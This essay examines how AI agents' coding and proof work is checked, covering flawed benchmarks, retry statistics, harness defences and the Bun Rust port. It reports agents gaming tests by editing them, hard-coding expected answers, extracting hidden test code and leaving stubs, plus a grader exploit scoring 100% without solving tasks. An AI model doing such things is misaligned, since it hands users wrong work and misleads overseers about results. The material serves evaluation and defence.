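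Bastounis and colleagues attribute the problem to how a model translates a written argument into Lean. The model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal statement. If the written argument contains an error, the model has to find a different argument to get its code accepted.

They found mismatches in a much larger case. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a proof, with accompanying Lean code, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper states that four additional derivatives, which measure how sharply a function changes, are enough to control a certain quantity. The corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument and proves a different bound on the pressure.

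None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know if the theorem is true, as long as the Lean proof is of the right statement. But mathematicians also reuse the smaller results inside a paper, and anyone who builds on the version with four derivatives is relying on a claim that the corresponding Lean code doesn't establish. A reviewer still needs to check the written manuscript, and can use the Lean code to find where the two diverge.

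Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result rules out a program that translates every possible text perfectly, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its Lean version.

### Work with no ready test

Without a formal version, even a mathematical proof depends on expert opinion. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

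Most reports, designs and data analyses have no formal version, and no single test can determine whether one is correct as a whole, but executable checks can still test parts of them.

A data analysis gives a verifier the most to check, if the agent hands over its code as well as its conclusions. A harness can rerun the code on the original data in a clean environment and compare every number with the report. This catches figures that the agent made up, mistyped or took from an earlier version. It doesn't catch a mistake in the method, because the rerun repeats the mistake and produces the same number.

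Suppose an agent reports revenue from 1,000 orders worth $100 each. To add the customers' regions, it combines the list of orders with a list of customers in which some customers appear twice. If those customers placed 80 of the orders, the combined table has 1,080 rows, and the report gives revenue of $108,000. Running the code again gives the same figure, but adding up the original orders gives $100,000, which exposes the error. The oracle is the known property that adding a region to each order can't change the total.

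A checker can also test an analysis on invented data. If the checker creates a dataset in which one group earns exactly 10% more than another, the code should recover that difference. If the checker then shuffles the group labels at random, the difference should mostly disappear. Neither test requires knowing the answer for the real data.

In a written report, a program can recompute percentages and totals, confirm that the text and the tables give the same figures, and search a cited document for each quotation. It can also check whether a reference exists and lists the right authors, which could have caught the false names in Song's draft. A program can't easily tell whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it, so a reviewer has to read the passage in the source.

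Rendering a design helps to verify it. Valid web page code can still put one label on top of another, which is obvious on screen. A program can load the page at several screen sizes, measure whether any text runs outside its box, and press every button to see if something happens. A reviewer can then look at the screenshots as well as the code, as Zhang and colleagues' most successful critics did on visual tasks.

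After these checks, fewer questions require judgement, and they are better defined. In the revenue report, a program can confirm the total, the regional figures and the chart. Deciding whether a sale belongs to the month of the order or the month of the payment still requires judgement, because it depends on what the person who requested the report wants to know.

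## How executable checks mislead

An executable check can mislead in four ways, and the leap-year function can illustrate each of them:

- The check accepts wrong work. The tests cover 2024, 2023 and 1900, so a function without the rule about 400 passes.
- The check rejects correct work. The tests call the function by a name that the request never mentioned, so a correct function with a different name fails.
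- The agent games the check. Its function contains a list of the tested years with the expected answers, and calculates nothing.
- The check omits something the user needs. The function is right about every year, but the project already had one that did the same job, and its developers don't want to maintain two.

These failures need different remedies. Adding the year 2000 to the tests would expose the missing rule but wouldn't make the tests accept a different name. Hiding the tests would prevent an agent from passing them with a list of answers. The duplicate function would go undetected whichever years were tested.

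### Tests that accept wrong work

To find out how often tests accept wrong programs, researchers can write more tests and run them on the programs that passed the old ones. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend HumanEval and MBPP in this way. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used them to recheck programs by models of different strengths, and found that the weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In one task, which was to return only the positive numbers in a list, a solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for larger inputs.

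The problem can be much worse in large programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from one that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. For a database, separate visible tests checked whether the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification called for these combinations, and a reference program passed both sets of tests, so a correct program should have passed both too.

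The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the harness searched for better versions. When the reference program had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. For jobs of more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size was only a rough predictor of the gap, and some small jobs also had subtle interactions between features.

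Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this difference a reward hacking gap. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward without accomplishing the intended task, but the gap also includes ordinary failures, in which an agent built features that worked separately but didn't share data properly. The work passed the visible tests in both cases. Letting agents take more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse as they continued.

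### Retrying until the tests pass

A harness can let an agent keep trying until its work passes the tests. If the tests were perfect, even a weak agent would be reliable given enough computing time. Stroebl and colleagues argue that imperfect tests limit how reliable the result can be, however many times the agent tries.

Suppose a share p of the agent's attempts is correct. Correct work always passes, and wrong work passes with probability q. On any attempt, the harness accepts correct work with probability p and wrong work with probability (1 − p)q, so

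P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If an agent retries after each rejection and every attempt has the same chance of being correct, work that passes on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than work that passes on the first. Suppose a check passes every correct attempt and 10% of incorrect ones. Accepted work is then correct 71% of the time when 20% of attempts are correct, but only 34% of the time when 5% are.

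More attempts make the harness more likely to accept at least one. The table shows the outcomes for q = 0.1 as percentages of tasks.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| 20% | 10 | 68.8 | 27.5 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 27.3 | 51.8 | 20.9 |

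With ten attempts, the weaker agent solves more than five times as many tasks as it does with one, but it also produces wrong work that looks finished on more than half of all tasks. Even with unlimited attempts, it would be right on only 34% of tasks, so an agent that got 40% right on its first attempt would beat it. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that this happens with real models on HumanEval+, where several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

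The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. If difficulty varies, accepted work is less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the tasks are like the first two rows of the table and half like the last two. Accepted work is then correct 59% of the time with one attempt and 55% with ten, because a growing share of accepted work comes from the hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues saw this decline in their data, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models.

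Whether retrying is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If wrong work does c times as much harm as correct work does good, accepting work is worthwhile only when more than c / (1 + c) of it is correct. For c = 4, that threshold is 80%, which neither agent in the table reaches. When Stroebl and colleagues applied this value of c to their samples, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they examined, even if computing was free.

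Better tests raise the ceiling, and so does a review of the work that passes. For the weaker agent, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 34% to 84%. If a reviewer with recall r and false alarm rate f also has to approve the work, the share becomes

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)q(1 − r)].

A reviewer that catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones would raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 34% to 54% for the weaker agent, and from 71% to 85% for the stronger one. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the tests have already removed the most obvious faults and those that remain are harder to spot.

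The ceiling applies most strictly when each attempt starts afresh, as in the study by Stroebl and colleagues. Their study also used short functions, human-written tests and models from 2024 or earlier. An agent that reads the error messages and revises its work can raise p from one attempt to the next, but it may also learn what the tests check, which raises q.

The assumption that correct work always passes is also optimistic. If the tests rejected half of all correct work, only 56% of the stronger agent's accepted work would be correct, because wrong work would still pass as often as before.

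### Tests that reject correct work

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified combines a reported software issue with tests that developers wrote for their own fix. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older one. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 problems remained.

Many of the remaining problems were still faulty, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that an OpenAI model called o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

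- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the code that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, but the more detailed account attributes the flaws to the tests, the problem description or both.

In one task, a diagram from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had to show the kinds of value that a program declares. The developers' fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, and the tests imported that function by name. A solution that drew the right diagram without a function of that name would fail before any test could check the diagram. Another task came from a change to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues at once. The task description covered only one of the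 issues that the tests checked, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a capable model kept failing them. Faulty tests are one reason for such failures, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole set. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because it did not examine the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count unless the two used different standards.

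A flawed test does not reject every correct solution, so the share of flawed problems is a poor guide to how often an agent's correct work fails. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into a project) to examine 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They found at least one correct patch for only one of the 27 issues covered (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

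Flawed tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer in training. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced it. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. All the frontier models in the audit could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks.

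OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter first looked at the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then examined those 286 tasks:

| Examined by | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
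|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five for each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole set, but it leaves out any broken task that the filter missed. Besides unfair rejections, the estimate includes tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of all the tasks, and the engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4%. These figures measure how many tasks could accept wrong work, not how many wrong solutions they accepted.

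On the same 731 tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agents judged 200 of the 731 broken, which leaves 531. So the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, and memorized solutions could explain others. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

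OpenAI traces much of the problem to how developers write tests. A developer who submits a fix writes tests for that particular fix, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. The same can happen when a company gives an agent an old ticket and the tests from the original change. A reviewer that sees the request can help by asking which requirement each failed test checks. If a test doesn't check any requirement, it may be wrong, and the agent shouldn't change correct code to satisfy it.

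### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that meets a wrong test can report it or find some way to make it pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do the latter, by altering the tests of existing tasks to contradict the descriptions. The *one-off* version changes a single expected answer, for example to 3 where the description implies 2. The *conflicting* version keeps the right answer and adds a test that requires a different one. The instructions tell agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradict the description. No honest solution can pass, so the share of tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

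GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on short contest problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the behaviour into four kinds. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, changed how the program compares values, or made the program return different answers to the same input at different times. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four approaches.

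An agent may pass a test that conflicts with the description without any dishonest motive, because it believes the test is right and the description is out of date. But the instructions specified which one to follow, and the user gets wrong work whatever the motive. Instructing GPT-5 to stop and identify flawed tests lowered its cheating rate on the conflicting contest problems to 1%, from 92% under a looser prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

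Zhong and colleagues also changed the harness. The table shows the results on tasks based on SWE-bench.

| Change | Cheating on altered tasks | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Fell |
| Let agents read the tests but not change them | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Better than with hidden tests |
| Let agents stop and ask for a person | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Fell slightly |
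| Allow several submissions, with feedback on failures | Average rose from 33% to 38% | Average rose from 80% to 83% |

Letting an agent ask for help is easy to add, but many harnesses only send failed work back. Consistent with the retry formula, feedback on failures helped agents solve ordinary tasks but also led them to cheat more often. Protecting the test files from edits is sensible but not sufficient, because an agent that can read a test can still write code tailored to it.

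Cheating can make an agent's ability almost impossible to measure. METR measures ability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
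|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 | – |

The standard method is to count cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR had access to the model's reasoning. It cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

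Some of the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited were hidden. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Hiding tests works only if the agent cannot reach them, and many harnesses run the agent's work and the grader in the same environment. According to *Veritas* (2026), an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent's work could modify, then accepted the output as valid.

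*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, treats everything the agent wrote as potentially hostile. Its defences address different forms of gaming:

- The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any finished program left in the workspace.
- The agent's code runs under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the file with the score. The grader stops all the agent's processes before it calculates that score.
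- For public test suites, the grader adds altered versions with new expected answers, so memorised answers don't help.
- Some test programs have to end in an error. An agent can't pass these by building a language interpreter that runs every program to completion, including those that should fail.

In *SpecBench*, an agent asked to build a compiler delivered 2,900 lines of code that looked up the visible tests' inputs in a table. Altered tests would have caught this, but the clean rebuild would not have helped because the table was part of the source code.

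These defences take time, because someone has to write the altered tests and a clean build of a large project can be slow. An ordinary company probably doesn't need all of them for a small internal change, but it can easily keep a copy of the tests where the agent cannot edit it and run the final check from that copy.

A model can also review work that has passed its checks. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of successful attempts. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%.

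Claude Opus 4, acting as the reviewer, missed a problem in a change to Django's database settings. The task was to stop using two old setting names, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority over the new one when both were present. The agent wrote code that passed the test and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older software. The reviewer accepted this explanation and approved the work. A reviewer has to compare the result with the request, because a well-justified change may still not be what the user asked for.

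The false alarm rate of these reviews is less certain. Some flagged attempts came from the unaltered tasks, which an honest solution could pass. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of those attempts and found that most contained real cheating.

### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

An honest agent may pass correct tests and still produce work that people do not want. To measure this, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review patches from five models. The maintainers reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

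The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had accepted all of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw merge rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Results were similar when patches counted as acceptable if the maintainers considered them more than 80% of the way to being ready.

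Code quality was one of the main reasons for rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests even though they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted therefore arose partly because the tests didn't cover code quality and partly because they checked correctness poorly.

Better test scores did not always mean more usable patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed, but on many issues where the earlier model's patch failed the tests, the later model's patch failed only on code quality. This is progress, and a maintainer may need less time to tidy such a patch than to write one. But someone who saw only the test scores would have expected many more mergeable patches.

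METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison used changes of more than 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

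A test can omit rules of conduct as well as code quality. *Veritas* gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. Company policy may require the agent to get confirmation before sending the money and to report the refund afterwards, but the customer's request mentions neither step. A test that checks whether the customer received the right amount would pass an agent that skipped both. The check needs the request, the policy, and a record of the agent's actions in order.

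Developers can write tests for some of these omissions. A program can enforce a naming convention, measure the size of a patch or confirm that an approval came before a payment. It is harder to specify whether a patch fits a project's design, so a reviewer who has the project's guidelines should judge that. The agents in METR's experiment never got such a review, which may explain part of the gap.

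### Whether checks have to keep changing

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no single check can solve this problem permanently. A check should establish whether an agent did what a person intended, but developers cannot measure intentions directly, so they measure something related, such as a test result. That measure becomes less informative as the agent gets better at satisfying it, so verification has to develop along with the agents. The paper studies four kinds of check for training Alibaba's Qwen models: executable tests, judges that assess how a product looks and works, evidence from users' interactions, and agents that evaluate the work more freely.

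The argument applies most directly to training, where a model is repeatedly rewarded for whatever passes. An agent doing one task in a company's harness is under much less pressure to exploit a weak test, although it may have learned to do so in training.

Other studies give the argument mixed support. SWE-bench Verified needed replacing less than two years after OpenAI cleaned it, but largely because of faulty tests and memorised answers rather than because agents had become better at satisfying the measure. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models tended to cheat more, but in *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. More capable agents may be better at exploiting tests but have less need to do so.

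Some checks stay reliable however capable the agent is. Comparing the leap-year function with a correct calendar, year by year, is one of them, as long as the agent can't tamper with the comparison. The argument that checks become less reliable as agents become more capable is most convincing for checks that sample only a small part of what the user wants, as most test suites do. A development team can check for this in its own harness by keeping some tests hidden and comparing the pass rates. If agents' scores rise on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the visible tests are no longer a good guide.

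## Combining the checks in one large project

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves. In May 2026, he had agents translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory mistakes. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he checked the result with fresh reviewers, adversarial instructions, a compiler and a large test suite.

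Sumner has a stake in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs on Bun. Most of the figures about the port come from him.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and its developers kept finding places where it used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or never freed it. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it to Rust. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Checking the port was feasible because Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Bun runs them itself, so the same tests work for the Zig and Rust versions.

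### Rules, reviewers and a trial run

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Agents then went through every field in Bun's data structures and proposed how long the memory behind it had to last. Two reviewers checked each proposal. Another round of review looked for conflicts between the guide and the list of proposals, and Sumner read both documents himself. A mistake in either could have spread to hundreds of files, so it was easier to fix at this stage.

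Most of the later work went through four agents. An implementer wrote the code, two reviewers in separate contexts looked for reasons it would fail, and a fourth agent applied their suggestions. The reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner argues, much like Myers in his first argument, that whoever writes the code wants it accepted, and Sumner thinks this is true of Claude too.

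In at least one stage, the reviewers must have needed more than the diff (the changed lines), although in an illustration in Sumner's account the reviewer sees nothing else. In a trial run on three files, they had to confirm that the Rust code followed the porting guide and the list, and that it behaved like the original Zig code, which is the specification in a translation. They therefore needed all of these as well as the diff.

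The first attempt to translate all the files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one workspace, and some ran version-control commands in git that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands, along with slow ones such as running the compiler, and divided the agents among four copies of the code. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers read every line before it was added, but none of the code worked yet.

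### From compiler errors to six platforms

Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 *crates*, units that the compiler can process separately. After agents removed the circular dependencies between the crates, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness ran the compiler on each crate, saved the errors to a file and divided them among agents. For each group of errors, one agent made repairs, two reviewed them and one applied the reviewers' suggestions. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

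The next step was a series of *smoke tests*, quick runs that show whether a program works at all. The easiest was printing Bun's version number. At first the parts wouldn't link into a single program, and once they did, the program crashed on startup. Agents then worked through Bun's other commands until it could run a test file.

After that, they took about 100 random test files at a time and repaired the failures. Some of Bun's tests use up all the machine's network connections or start around 10,000 processes. Sumner found that asking agents to be careful wasn't enough, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times.

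Finally, an automated build system ran the whole suite on six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. Within two days of the first run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The suite passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on Windows last. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after a build passed on all six platforms and he confirmed that the tests were really running. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.39 million comparisons in 60,624 tests.

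According to the build history in Sumner's account, at least three earlier builds had also passed everywhere, and later ones failed again while agents were still changing the code. Unreliable tests may explain some of those failures. Even so, a pass applies only to the version the tests ran on.

At least one test failed because the Rust version of Bun improved on the Zig version. The test checked that Bun failed to read a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep, because the Zig version ran out of stack, a type of working memory. The Rust version used less stack and read the whole file.

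### Faults that got past one check

One fault that reviewers caught involved the pipes that carry the output of a program started by Bun. To close a pipe, Bun calls libuv, a C library. Libuv keeps the address of the pipe's memory, finishes closing the pipe on its next round of work, and then calls a function that frees the memory.

In the translated code, the pipe belonged to a variable that went out of scope straight after the call to libuv, so Rust automatically freed its memory. Libuv was then using freed memory, which the final function would have freed a second time. The fix was to stop Rust from freeing that memory automatically.

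The code compiled because Rust's compiler tracks memory ownership only within Rust code, so it can't detect that a C library still needs the memory. The reviewer found the fault by applying its knowledge of libuv, where closing is asynchronous. A test that closed such a pipe could also have caught it. However, freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so an ordinary test might pass by luck. AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports the use of freed memory as it happens, would make the test far more reliable.

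The agents could also easily get code to compile without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get all the crates to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, valid placeholder code that accepts the right inputs but doesn't do the job. They also began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

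A test that calls a stubbed function would fail because the result is missing or wrong, but Bun couldn't run any tests at that stage. A reviewer with the Zig file could find the stub immediately, since the original function does something and the translation doesn't, but one who saw only the changed lines might have taken it for a deliberate first step.

At least one placeholder remained in the translated code. The part of Bun that locates imported files stores long filenames in blocks of 2,048. The translation set the block size to 64, with a comment that this was a stand-in until a later phase. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, and a mistake carried over from the Zig code then made Bun crash. Bun's tests evidently didn't use that many filenames, but a text search for "stand-in" would have found the comment in seconds.

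By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the port had introduced), and the team had fixed all of them. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The table gives three examples, with a check that could have caught each.

| Fault | Why it was easy to miss | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging check also added a file to a list. Rust removes such checks from the released program, so the file never joined the list | The two versions look alike, and the debugging build worked | Running the tests on the released build |
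| The Zig code ignored a stray last byte in some text, but the Rust code crashed | It needs malformed input | Feeding the same random bytes to both versions |
| The Zig code processed colour markers before inserting a package's name, but the Rust code did it afterwards, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | Nothing crashes | Comparing the exact output of both versions |

Reviewers who compare a translation line by line are likely to miss faults like these, especially if they run the same model as the implementer and share its misunderstanding of Rust. Nobody knows whether a model from another family would have noticed more. Sumner still had the Zig version, an ideal reference for differential tests, but he describes no systematic comparison of the two versions on random inputs. After the merge, the team began round-the-clock fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. By July, the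 fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests.

### Objections and later use

Andrew Kelley, who had his own stake as the creator of Zig, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he hadn't expected the technology to manage such a port. In his main objection, he asks why anyone should trust the test suite as a check on a million lines of unreviewed code if it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version.

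This is partly right, as the 19 regressions show. But to be useful here, the suite only had to show that the new version did what the old one did, which is easier than finding Bun's old bugs. "Unreviewed" is fair only if it refers to review by people. Two model reviewers read each change, and Sumner read much of the code and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, but no person read all of it.

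Kelley also argues that projects remove bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, and that Bun's team could have made some of the improvements Sumner reports without leaving Zig. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed the Zig version continuously, while Kelley recalls the team telling him that it did no fuzzing. Neither offers evidence that would settle the disagreement.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing its rules, trial run and sequence of checks. It describes the procedure fairly, but a good procedure doesn't guarantee that the port turned out well.

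Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that other critics claimed some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but this doesn't rule out editing them. Some edits could be legitimate, as with the deeply nested file. Comparing the test files before and after the port, and checking what justifies each new expected answer, would settle this.

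Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release. Between 9 and 27 July, the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated contributor rose from 1,277 to 2,475. This suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them. It isn't a count of faults, because an open pull request may be a repair, a new feature or a duplicate.

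By then, many people were already using the new code through Claude Code, which had contained it since 17 June. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed, apart from a faster start on Linux. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code contained the new code. He searched his installed copy and found the unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust files. Wide use is good evidence that the port handles what Claude Code needs, but Claude Code uses only part of Bun.

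Prisma, a company that hosts applications, found that the stable version of Bun leaked memory on its service and couldn't restore database connections after a paused machine resumed. Prisma tested the Rust version under the same conditions and chose it for a public beta. These tests provide evidence that Bun's own suite didn't, because they came from an outside user with real failures to reproduce.

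The stable release followed within a month of Lockwood's count. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features. The next version fixed 202 more issues, and Bun's release notes label at least 15 of them as regressions from 1.4. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. The notes don't distinguish regressions caused by the port from those caused by new features, so the port may have caused more than 19 regressions. Ordinary updates also cause regressions. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) fixes one introduced in the previous version.

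Even a flawless port would show little about which checks were worth having. Sumner ran it once, and nobody repeated the work with one reviewer, balanced instructions, a reviewer from another model family, or tests alone. He shows three faults that reviewers caught and says there were many more, but gives neither a total nor a false alarm rate. The port therefore can't settle whether adversarial reviewers do better than balanced ones.

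Few projects could copy these conditions either. Willison's *9 posts tagged “bun”* (2026) calls the test suite crucial because it could be used to check any version of Bun. Willison also quotes the developer Paul Dix, who thinks critics undersell the port when they say it was easy with an existing program to compare against. Dix has a point, since agents still had to write a million lines of working code. But for most projects, building such a reference would take the most work, and a new feature has no earlier version to check it against.

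### Setting up the checks for ordinary work

A team with a much smaller project can still copy parts of the arrangement, starting with the order of the checks. Suppose one check costs a and rejects a share p of changes, and another costs b and rejects a share q. If they reject changes independently and a rejection ends the sequence, the average cost per change is

a + (1 − p)b with the first check first, or b + (1 − q)a with the second check first.

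The check with the lower ratio of cost to rejection rate should go first. For example, if compiling costs 1 cent and rejects 20% of changes, and a model's review costs 50 cents and rejects 30%, compiling first costs an average of 41 cents per change and reviewing first costs about 51. Compiling first also keeps the model from spending time on errors that the compiler would report anyway.

In the translation stage, Sumner's reviewer agents read the code before it could compile. This order made sense because the program was incomplete and dozens of agents would have been waiting for the compiler. Neither reason applies to a small change in a working program, where the usual order would be to compile the code, run quick tests, run the full suite, and then have a reviewer read the change.

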